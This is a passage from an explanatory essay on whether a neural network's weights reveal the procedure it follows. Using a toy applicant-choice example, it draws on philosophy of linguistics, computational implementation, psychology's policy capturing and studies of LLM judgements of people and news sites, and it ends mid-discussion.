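# Whether a model's weights reveal the decision procedure it follows at inference

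## What is being asked when we ask how a model decides?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are the strongest programs for recognising images or playing Go. Programmers write the general form of the calculations, and training supplies the numbers used in them. Training is an automatic process that runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the wanted ones, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, many times over. If such a program judges one job applicant better than another, nobody can look up the rule in the source code, because nobody wrote one. The developers do have all the numbers, so it is natural to suppose that the rule is somewhere in them.

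### Weights, activations and a single pass

Training determines the network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. Inference here means running the trained model on an input to get an output, not drawing conclusions. During inference, the network produces a different set of numbers, called activations.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The last layer produces the output, and one trip from input to output is called a pass. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the output is a probability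 for every token that could come next. The software builds a reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running another pass. Language models also use attention, which carries information between positions in the text, but this too is arithmetic with fixed weights. The weights therefore stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each one.

Full access to a model's weights is fairly common. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model to date. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can run any input, record every activation, change any weight and run the input again, which is far more access than anyone has to a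 brain.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accepted that a network's weights and elementary operations describe it completely, but denied that this description amounts to understanding. They wrote that nobody they knew could say how a network tells a cat from a dog, except by gesturing at those weights and operations. They attributed the problem to the length of the description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go, and they expected that a network trained on a complicated world would also resist short description. On this view, an explanation has to be much shorter than the thing it explains, so a list of trillions of multiplications doesn't qualify.

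The argument has less force against modest questions than it seems to. Even if a network has no short description as a whole, the way it makes one kind of judgement might fit on a page. The evidence has also changed since 2019. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. But if he is right, it is because people did a great deal of work to interpret the weights, which were not an explanation by themselves.

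### Function, procedure and representation

The question "how does it decide?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it may only want to know which output goes with which input, which is the function the network computes. Or they may want the decision procedure, the sequence of intermediate steps by which the network gets from the input to the judgement. Or they may want to know what information is present along the way, such as whether anything in the activations tracks an applicant's age. A representation, in this sense, is information about the input or the task that an observer can read from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

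Two networks can compute the same function and differ in nearly everything else. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks so small that their whole function fits in one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns a colour, so running it on every pixel draws an image that records its output on every possible input. One network, which came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, draws a skull. The researchers trained a second network conventionally to draw precisely the same skull. Every inner neuron also has a value at every pixel, so they could draw each neuron as an image too and see how each network built up the skull. The evolved network came close to having a separate part for each aspect of the image. In the conventionally trained network, the work on a single aspect was scattered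 over disconnected pieces, which interfered with others that should have been independent. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network produced far more orderly variations on the skull. The paper calls this setting a toy domain, and nobody can draw the whole function of a language model this way, but it is a convincing demonstration that a network's outputs do not determine its internals.

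It is easy to confuse what a model represents with the procedure it follows. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic test from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, somebody moves it to the green one while he is out, and the question is where he will look. A model that answers "blue" may be keeping track of Maxi's belief, or its training data may have contained the test along with the answer. A researcher can investigate further by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property from the activations, here where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it to answer. To test whether it is, the researcher has to change the encoded belief from blue to green and see whether the answer changes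 too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also warns that finding a pattern in the activations cannot on its own establish that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour.

These distinctions go back to David Marr, who studied vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he argued that the nervous system needs to be described at four "nearly independent" levels, which he later reduced to three. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes their physical form. Marr's own example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds, so the order of the groceries does not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how it carries digits, and the implementation level covers whether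 it uses cogs or chips. A network's function falls roughly at the computational level and its weights at the implementation level. Procedure and representation both belong to the algorithmic level, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides for networks into "semantic interpretation", the study of representations, and "algorithmic interpretation", the study of algorithms. Marr's levels fit networks imperfectly. As Ku and colleagues note, neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since a network has no program stored apart from the weights that carry it out.

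### Two ways to choose between applicants

A small example shows exactly how function and procedure differ. A team leader has to choose between two applicants, Ana and Ben, and knows whether each has experience with the topic, has a strong reference, and speaks a second language. These three yes/no facts, or cues, matter to the leader in that order.

Procedure A checks the cues in order, stops at the first one on which the applicants differ, and picks the applicant with the "yes". Procedure B gives each applicant 4 points for experience, 2 for the reference and 1 for the language, and picks the applicant with the higher total. If the applicants are alike on all three cues, both procedures choose by coin flip.

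Psychologists have studied both rules for decades as accounts of how people choose. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) lists them among its standard theories under their usual names, Take The Best for the stopping rule and Weighted Additive for the scoring rule. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* describes them with a similar story, in which a leader picks applicants for a research team.

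| Ana (experience, reference, language) | Ben (experience, reference, language) | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no, no | no, yes, yes | stops at experience, picks Ana | 4 against 3, picks Ana |
| yes, no, yes | yes, yes, no | stops at reference, picks Ben | 5 against 6, picks Ben |
| no, yes, yes | no, yes, no | stops at language, picks Ana | 3 against 2, picks Ana |

The agreement in the table is no accident of the rows. Suppose the applicants differ on experience. The one who has it is 4 points up, and the other can win back at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the total must favour the applicant whom Procedure A has already picked. Suppose they match on experience and differ on the reference. Then one is 2 points up and the other can recover only 1. If only the language differs, it decides the matter under both procedures. That covers every case. (Another way to see it is that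 the eight possible sets of answers score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, each exactly once, like three-digit binary numbers. Comparing binary numbers by size gives the same result as comparing them digit by digit from the left.)

Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* compares deciding by the first cue that differs with adding up all the weighted cues. With yes/no cues, the two rules always make the same choice if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. Across yes/no versions of 51 real datasets, on subjects from medicine to sport, an average of only 17% of the fitted scoring rules met that condition. Even so, the two rules commonly agreed on nearly every pair. In the median dataset, they made the same choice for 96% of pairs.

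The two procedures differ in everything between the input and the choice. On the first row of the table, Procedure B produces scores of 4 and 3, while Procedure A produces no scores and never uses Ben's reference. This difference can change the choice once the cues are no longer all yes/no. If the last cue becomes the number of extra languages, at one point each, Ana might have only experience and Ben only five extra languages. Procedure A would still choose Ana, but Procedure B would choose Ben by 5 to 4. Someone who had seen only yes/no cases could not have predicted which candidate would be chosen.

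Both procedures can take the form of a network. A single neuron can carry out something close to Procedure B, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 on Ana's cues and −4, −2 and −1 on Ben's, where a positive result means Ana. Procedure A is harder to implement because an ordinary network cannot stop early. Each layer does its sums whatever the earlier layers produced. The nearest equivalent is a network in which a difference on experience blocks the other cues, so that the reference has no effect on later layers. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to follow a procedure, and the answer determines whether this network counts as "stopping at the first difference" and whether the single neuron "forms totals" when it only computes the gap between them.

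### Three kinds of account

A behavioural account describes how a system judges using only its inputs and outputs. From it we can tell exactly which applicants get picked, but not whether the system stopped or added. Psychologists who sort people into "stoppers" and "adders" by their choices rely on cases where the two rules conflict, as *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* does. With three yes/no cues weighted 4, 2 and 1, the two rules never conflict.

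A process-level account uses the traces a system leaves while reaching its judgement. In people, these include eye movements. A leader who never looks at the references is probably not adding them up. In language models, the main trace is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. "Ana has experience and Ben does not, so Ana" reads like Procedure A, and "Ana 4, Ben 3" reads like Procedure B. The text alone can show which procedure it describes, but not whether that description matches the computation that produced the choice.

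A mechanistic account refers to the system's internal parts and tests its claims by intervening on them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces such accounts, as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. They repeat a comparison by the researcher Chris Olah, who likens the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, where all the machine instructions are visible but the programmer's variable names and comments are gone. Some of the field's methods only observe a network, while others alter it and record what changes.

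Of the three kinds of account, only this one could in principle distinguish Procedure A from Procedure B directly. A researcher would look for activations that behave like totals, 4 for Ana and 3 for Ben on the first row of the table, and then add 2 to Ben's total during a pass. This should change the choice to Ben if the network follows Procedure B, but a network that follows Procedure A has no totals to change.

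The intervention is the main evidence here. The raw cues are present in the input of either network, so a probe could learn to do the adding itself and "find" a total of 4 inside a network that never computes one. Looking inside a model is therefore not enough to explain its mechanism. Even a successful intervention doesn't guarantee that only one procedure fits, since there are proofs that several different explanations can pass the same tests on the same network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks' mechanisms and towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is monitoring that inspects activations directly, because the team expects a model's outputs and written reasoning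 to reveal less as models improve. Such a monitor can be useful if it detects what a model represents when it acts, even if nobody knows the steps that led there.

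## When does a system follow a procedure rather than merely fit it?

Philosophers debated this question decades before anyone could examine the inside of a neural network, and their main example was grammar. English speakers can tell well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones, and linguists can write more than one set of rules that separates them in the same way. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that only one of these sets is correct, because speakers unconsciously know it. Critics asked what could make that set correct if its rivals allow the same sentences. The same problem arises when we try to tell whether a system comparing job applicants follows Procedure A, which stops at the first difference, or Procedure B, which adds up points.

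### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars, one old-fashioned and based on Latin, the other modern and streamlined. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences. Once the boys have learned English, both grammars fit everything they say, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes the behavior truly, as the law of falling bodies fits a stone. A rule guides behavior only if it helps cause it, and he also required that people know the rule and be able to state it. By that standard, no grammar guides native speakers, and no rule guides a network that plays Go.

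Chomsky needed something between merely fitting a rule and consciously following one, a rule that shapes what people say although they cannot state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it, given that equivalent grammars generate the same sentences. He thought the evidence would have to come from some other disposition, such as which inferences a speaker accepts. His test case was a sentence with three parts, ABC, which one grammar divides into AB and C and another into A and BC. He argued that asking native speakers which division is real would not help, because linguists themselves did not yet know what the question meant.

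Chomsky objected that this takes too narrow a view of the evidence. Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, restated his position that evidence about a grammar can come from speakers' judgements, but also from how people acquire language, how brain damage disrupts it, or any other source. The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, credits him with the related point that theories people call equivalent usually agree on only part of the evidence. Pylyshyn adds that a well-defined claim is not empty just because nobody has yet invented an experiment to test it.

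Psychologists played clicks during sentences and found that listeners tended to hear them as shifted towards a phrase boundary. *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* quotes Chomsky as saying that, for the time being, the result was better evidence about whether the experiment worked than about the boundaries, because linguists already had much stronger grounds for placing those. It makes sense to be equally cautious about any new method of looking inside a network, and to check first that it works on cases where researchers already know the answer.

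King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky is generally thought to have answered Quine, but King disagrees. Chomsky seems right that more evidence was available. But listing possible sources of evidence does not establish what pattern in the evidence would favour one set of rules over another. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such a pattern in 1981.

### What breaks together

Evans used a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred sentences. One theory of what the sentences mean is a list with a hundred entries. Another has an axiom for each name and each predicate, plus a rule for combining them. The two theories agree on what every sentence means. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts Evans's proposal that tacitly knowing the axioms means having one disposition for each word. Wright (1986) explained that, on this proposal, the right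 theory has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up those dispositions.

Damage and learning can both reveal that structure. A speaker who has the axioms and loses one name loses all ten sentences containing it at once, while someone who memorised the list can lose any one sentence and keep the rest. A speaker with the axioms who learns an eleventh name can immediately use it with all ten predicates, which someone who memorised the list cannot do.

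The test also applies to the applicants. Three yes/no cues allow eight profiles, so there are 64 ways to pair Ana with Ben. A third system could memorise the right choice for each pairing, and damage to one entry in its memory would then affect only that pairing. Procedures A and B each have a part that handles experience, and if that part fails, the choice depends on the reference and the language instead. Of the 64 choices, 12 then reverse and 8 become coin flips. In all 20 of those pairings exactly one applicant has experience, and the choices fail together because they all relied on the same part.

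Removing the experience part cannot distinguish Procedure A from Procedure B, because it has the same effect as presenting two applicants who both lack experience, and the procedures agree on every such input. Weakening the part can distinguish them. Suppose experience now earns 2 points instead of 4, Ana has only experience, and Ben has everything else. Procedure B gives Ana 2 points and Ben 3, so it picks Ben. Procedure A still picks Ana, because it only checks whether the applicants differ on experience, and it can detect that difference as long as the weakened signal registers at all.

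Interpretability researchers remove or weaken parts of networks in a similar way, which they call ablation. The example suggests choosing an ablation that can distinguish the proposed procedure from a particular alternative, because the most obvious ablation may produce results that fit both.

Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal, found a case where the damage test gives the wrong answer. Suppose a speaker has only the memorised list, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two types of nutrient. When a supply fails, a whole row or column stops working, and the speaker loses every sentence with a particular name or predicate, as if an axiom had been lost. But the nutrients have nothing to do with what the cells store. Davies therefore added a test of revision. If a speaker learns that a name belongs to somebody else, correcting one axiom changes the meaning of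 all ten sentences containing that name, whereas the memorised list has to be corrected one cell at a time.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this closes the gap, since someone could devise a nutrient explanation for revision too. The nutrient problem is a practical one in networks, where many outputs might depend on a part that only keeps later activations within their normal range. Ablating that part would disrupt all those outputs, even if it carried no information about the applicants.

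Davies later generalized his requirement, calling it causal systematicity. When several inputs lead to outputs in a common pattern, a single component must be responsible for all of them. He thought networks with distributed representations would fail this requirement because the activations for a word such as "coffee" shift with its context, so no constant property engages the same component each time. Budding (2025) replies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that similar activations are enough, and that language models place words with similar meanings close together.

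Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. This is close to Davies's revision test, and Budding presents such interventions as an answer to Quine because they can distinguish systems that behave alike. She calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues later found that edits at other locations worked about as well. This is a serious weakness, because if an edit can succeed where the model does not normally look up the fact, its success is poor evidence of how the model normally answers. A stored fact is also much simpler than a procedure with several steps.

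Whether any of this counts as knowledge is a separate dispute. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn the family or slip it to an enemy, whereas a rat that once fell ill from it can only avoid it. Evans accepted that tacit knowledge of grammar is like the rat's state, since it is used only for speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state isn't knowledge. A claim that a system follows a procedure requires only the causal structure, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled.

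### What counts as a step

Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also compute those outputs by the same steps. On yes/no cues, Procedure A, Procedure B and the memorised table are weakly equivalent, but no two are strongly equivalent.

He also points out that people mean different things when they say that a system follows rules. They may mean only that the rules, taken together, describe what it does, as the laws of mechanics describe the planets. They may mean that each rule corresponds to something inside the system, so that it matters whether there are 30 rules or 40. Or they may mean that the system contains each rule explicitly, with a part for every symbol. Human vision interprets shading as if light usually came from above, but nobody believes that the visual system contains a statement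 to that effect. Claims about networks are usually of the second kind. If a network follows Procedure A, the procedure's checks on experience, reference and language should correspond to different things in the network, though nobody expects to find the procedure written out in the weights.

Psychologists often use response times as evidence about the steps a person follows. Pylyshyn says they would rightly prefer a theory in which response time reflects the number of operations performed to one that merely calculates it from an equation. A person following Procedure A, for example, should respond faster when experience settles the matter. Response time can't provide this evidence for a standard network in a single pass, because the network performs the same number of operations whichever cue decides.

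Counting steps also requires deciding what one step is. A calculator with a multiplication key computes 12 × 3 in one step, while a calculator that can only add must compute 12 + 12 + 12. Whether they follow the same procedure depends on whether multiplication counts as a basic operation. Without some limit on what counts as basic, one could treat the whole process from applicants' profiles to final choice as a single operation, and then any two systems with the same outputs would be strongly equivalent. Pylyshyn therefore separates the rules and representations a system uses from its functional architecture, the fixed set of operations available to it.

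For a network, a natural choice of basic operation is what one neuron does. On that choice, the single neuron that makes the same choices as Procedure B goes from cues to choice in one step, so it never forms a total for either applicant. It is strongly equivalent only to a variant of Procedure B that adds up the differences between the applicants. Similarly, the network in which a difference on experience blocks the later cues does not stop early. It matches a variant of Procedure A that examines every cue and cancels those after the deciding one. Someone who treats a whole layer as one operation would get different verdicts. They might have good reasons for treating it that way, but they should state that they are doing so.

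### Could a rock follow the procedure?

So far the argument has assumed that there is a fact about which steps a physical system goes through. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that any ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. Putnam's example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes, tiny outside influences keep changing a rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If "A" stands for whatever states the rock is in during minutes one, three, five and seven, and "B" for its states during minutes two, four and six, then the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does.

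The trick works for any other machine without inputs. John Searle similarly argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar. Putnam extended his own argument to machines with inputs and outputs, claiming that anything with the right outputs implements every automaton that produces them. If he was right, a system that chose the right applicants would be following both Procedure A and Procedure B, and there would be nothing to investigate inside it.

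Chalmers replies that the labels match only one run. To implement the machine, the rock would have to move to B whenever it was in A, however it got there and even if the surroundings had been slightly different. It would also have to make the right transitions from states that the run never visited. A recording of a chess game doesn't meet this requirement, because it contains only the moves that were played and can't respond to a different one.

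Chalmers goes on to show that this reply is not enough by itself. A rock meets the stricter condition for every machine without inputs if it has a clock, which reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. For machines with inputs, the same construction needs a dial and a complete record of the inputs so far. Chalmers compares a program that always outputs zero with one that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Adding the dial and the record to the first program leaves it in a different state after each history of inputs. One can then label each state with whatever the prime-tester would be doing after those inputs. By the definition so far, the first program tests for primes, although all the testing was done in assigning the labels.

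His solution is what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of separate values, such as Ana's total and Ben's total. Each value must correspond to its own physical region, and the system must make the correct transition from every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in practice. This defeats the labelling trick in any realistic system. For the trick to work, each part would have to carry a record of all the others, so a system with three parts would triple in size at every step and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size.

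Chalmers's definition answers Putnam's rock example, but he acknowledges that impossibly large false implementations still satisfy it. He suspects that it needs a further condition, perhaps that one uniform mechanism should underlie each transition. His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory, but dropping it altogether would allow the labelling trick again.

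Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that the features of interest in a neural network are typically spread over overlapping sets of neurons, and they extend the theory of interventions to cover such cases. The parts of a procedure therefore need not occupy separate sets of neurons, but a researcher must still be able to change one part without changing the others.

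Chalmers also accepts that one system can implement several automata at once. He thinks this doesn't threaten objectivity, because each description is still either true or false of the system. But it means that a network may follow more than one procedure, and that two correct accounts of it may differ in their level of detail.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to the whole strategy. He argues that, over a finite period, every open system passes through the sequence of states that a given program would produce on a particular run. Like Putnam, he was arguing against the idea that mental states are computational states, and it does seem odd that transitions that never happen should matter to whether a system has a mental state. The objection is much weaker against claims about procedures, because saying that a leader adds up points already implies something about what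 the leader would do with different applicants.

### What a claim about a network needs

Linguists are now having a version of this old argument about language models. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that the models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, citing behavioural tests but giving more weight to probing and causal interventions. Some of their critics stress that matching human behaviour does not justify conclusions about the algorithm behind it. Both sides therefore want evidence from inside the models. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories, algorithms that make sense to people but have no connection to the model's workings. Together, the philosophical arguments suggest what a claim such as "this network follows Procedure B" would have to include.

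- **The steps and the basic operations.** "It weighs up the cues" is too vague to test. The claim has to say whether the network forms two totals or one difference, and what it treats as a single step.
- **A restricted mapping from steps to parts.** Researchers should fix it before the test and keep it simple enough that it cannot do the computation itself, as the labels did for the prime-tester. With no limit on its complexity, it is a theorem that, under mild assumptions, some mapping will match any network to any algorithm.
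- **Correct predictions under intervention.** An intervention on Ben's total should work whichever cues produced that total, and should leave unrelated judgements alone. The tests should include combinations of values that the network would never reach by itself.
- **A named rival that predicts something else.** Deleting the experience cue is a poor test of Procedure B against Procedure A, however cleanly the network responds, and halving its weight is a good one.
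- **A range and an error rate.** A procedure may hold for yes/no cues and fail for the number of languages an applicant speaks. If the predictions come out right in 90% of cases, the remaining 10% may be noise, or they may be where a different procedure takes over.

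## Can the procedure be inferred from the judgements alone?

Most studies of how language models judge use only the models' outputs. Psychologists have long worked under much the same restriction with people, and their standard method is policy capturing, which gives a behavioural account of the judge. A researcher shows a judge many cases described by the same few cues, records the judgements, and uses multiple regression to find the weights that make a weighted sum of the cues match those judgements as closely as possible. For ratings based on three cues, the formula is J = A<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub> + A<sub>3</sub>X<sub>3</sub>, where J is the rating, each X is a cue and each A is its weight.

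### A formula that predicts the judge

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Hoffman asked what such a formula reveals about the person whose judgements it predicts. In one example, two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information and repeated the task several days later. The best weighted sum correlated 0.95 with the first judge's estimates and 0.83 with the second's. After Hoffman allowed for each judge's inconsistency between sessions, the sum predicted the first judge's estimates almost completely but left about 18% of the variation in the second's unexplained.

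Another of Hoffman's judges, a psychologist, rated people's sociability from test scores and said he looked for patterns, such as pairs of scores that counted only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a formula to follow this description, and its results correlated 0.88 with the ratings. A simpler weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But his formula may have been a poor translation of what the psychologist said, and a weighted sum can also approximate the results of rules that involve no adding.

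Hoffman himself denied that even a perfect fit reveals the judge's process. If X + Y predicts a judge's ratings, then so does √(X² + 2XY + Y²), as long as the scores are positive. The second formula involves squaring, multiplying and taking a root, but it gives the same predictions, so the ratings can't show which formula the judge uses. Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a word he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures. Like that formula, a paramorphic model of a judge can be correct and useful without describing the underlying structure.

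This did not bother Hoffman, who thought prediction was enough for scientific purposes, and for some purposes it certainly is. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) compared the weights that fitted clinical psychologists' judgements of patients with the weights that fitted the patients' actual diagnoses. The psychologists gave too much weight to signs of pathology. They could correct for that without knowing the steps that led to their judgements.

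Regression weights can be misleading even as a summary of behaviour. In Hoffman's example, regression assigns a weight of −0.57 to a cue the judge might never have seen, only because it correlates with another cue. He proposed a different measure of importance to avoid this.

### Why more choices would not help

The team leader's choice between Ana and Ben shows how badly policy capturing can mislead about procedure. Suppose the leader follows Procedure A, which stops at the first difference, and a researcher records the leader's choice for each of the 64 possible pairings. The researcher scores Ana as 1, Ben as −1 and a coin flip as 0, then regresses the scores on the differences between the applicants' cues. Experience decides every pair in which it differs, so it gets a weight of 1. The reference matters only when the applicants match on experience, which happens in half the pairs, so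 it gets 0.5. The language matters only when they match on both earlier cues, which happens in a quarter of the pairs, so it gets 0.25.

Those weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, the same as the points that Procedure B awards. Someone reading the regression would conclude that the leader adds points with Procedure B's weights, though this leader never adds anything. The regression explains 75% of the variation in the choices, and it would explain the same 75% for a leader who did add, because the two leaders make the same choices.

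Repeating the 64 pairs a thousand times would only produce 64,000 choices on which the procedures agree. New kinds of cases can rule out some procedures, but they leave others possible. In the earlier example, Ana has only experience and Ben has only five extra languages. If the leader picks Ana, that rules out adding with weights of 4, 2 and 1, but not adding with weights of 100, 10 and 1, under which Ben would need more than 100 extra languages to win. If the leader picks Ben, that rules out Procedure A, but not a rule that stops at the first difference unless the language gap is larger than three. No case can distinguish a leader who forms two totals and compares them from one who adds up the differences, because the two always make the same choice.

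Researchers have also applied a form of policy capturing to language models. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) ran 43,200 simulations in which OpenAI and Google models made decisions such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The simulations varied the competence, benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion of the person being trusted, and about 1,000 people made similar decisions. Competence and integrity generally increased trust in both models and people, but the formulas fitted to the decisions matched the models' much better than the people's. For donations, the formula explained less than 1% of the variation in people's decisions. In the loan scenario, most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman.

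Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), a news article about the study, reports that AI scores competence, integrity and kindness "almost like separate columns in a spreadsheet", whereas people form one overall impression. This amounts to claiming that the models follow something like Procedure B. Separate regression weights do not establish that claim, because a system that stops at the first difference also produces them. The models also rated the person's traits in the same session as they made the decision. Lerman and Dover say this could have inflated the results, and they acknowledge that the models' internal calculations remain largely opaque.

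### Timing and the order of search

Two people can make the same choices even if one stops at the first attribute that separates the options and the other adds up all the information. Psychologists who want to tell these procedures apart therefore also record measures such as decision time. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, a study of how people judge image quality, predicts a different pattern of times for each procedure. People who decide on the most important attribute alone should be equally fast whenever the options differ on it, even if the second attribute favours the other option. They should be slower when the options match on the first attribute and they have to consider the second. People who go through all the information should take equally long in every case.

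The order in which the leader looks up facts can provide similar evidence. If the facts about Ana and Ben are hidden until the leader clicks on them, a leader following Procedure A should open the two experience boxes first and, if they differ, stop there. Opening every box would count against Procedure A, although it would not show that the leader added anything up.

Decision times are harder to interpret than this suggests. In *Fast and effective*, 26 people each made 600 choices between job candidates. They were given the importance of each attribute and had too little time to deliberate, taking about 1.5 seconds per choice. The researchers classified 59% of them as using the weighted sum and only 29% as using Take The Best, or Procedure A. So people can choose quickly without ignoring most of the cues. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute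 decisions* describes experiments by Glöckner and Betsch in which an extra cue could even make people faster, provided it fitted well with the others. That is hard to explain if people take in cues one at a time, but makes sense if they process them in parallel. Inferring the steps from decision times therefore requires an assumption about whether the steps happen in sequence, which the times are supposed to help establish.

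Stopping and adding may also be two ends of a range. *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004) treats both as one process that gathers evidence cue by cue. One version ends as soon as any evidence favours an option, and the other ends only when no cues are left. A person could presumably stop somewhere in between.

Extra data can nonetheless change which procedure researchers infer. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model write small programs to predict how each of 72 people chose between gambles. When the language model also received what people had said aloud while deciding, the best program belonged to a different family of mechanisms for 69.4% of them. For many, it changed from a program that compares the options' values directly to one that first combines gains, losses and probabilities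 within each option. Predictions on new choices improved on average, though only for 59.7% of the participants. Some of the changes in family might have occurred without the extra data, because the paper doesn't report how often two searches using the same choices end in different families.

Timing a single pass cannot help with a language model, so the order in which it looks up information is more promising evidence. A researcher can make the model request each fact about the applicants through a tool and log the requests. From the log, the researcher can tell what information the model had when it chose, but not how it combined that information.

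### Six models rate the news

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tried to infer the procedure from outputs on a more realistic task. They collected homepage text from 2,302 news sites that had been classified as reliable or unreliable by NewsGuard, a company that rates outlets on editorial standards and transparency. Six models, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, then classified each site as reliable or unreliable without being given definitions of those terms. All six gave usable answers for 2,286 sites.

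The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. A second expert service, Media Bias/Fact Check, had rated 916 of the sites. The models often agreed with its high and low credibility ratings more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of its medium-credibility sites unreliable. The models were also more likely to call a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right than if it was in the centre or on the left.

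The researchers then had 50 people with no training in fact-checking follow the same procedure as a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The people and the agents each chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each chosen criterion and gave a verdict. The comparison covered 27 Italian sites. The agents rejected every site NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also 77% of the sites the people considered reliable. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about site ownership, which people rarely chose, while people cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

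Based on these results, Loru and colleagues suggest that the models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors" instead of contextual reasoning. *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, stated this as fact. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, went further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, writing that people check a claim against what they know, consider the source's record and ask whether the story makes sense, and that language models cannot do these things. But the study did not examine any model's activations or weights, so the claim can rest only on three kinds of output.

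The first is the keywords each model gave when asked to justify its rating and to list words on the page that had determined it. For unreliable sites, the models used words such as "conspiracy" and "misinformation". But a careful fact-checker limited to keywords might well choose the same ones, so they are poor evidence of a procedure based on words. The requested format also put the rating first, so a model that followed it gave its rating before it wrote any keywords.

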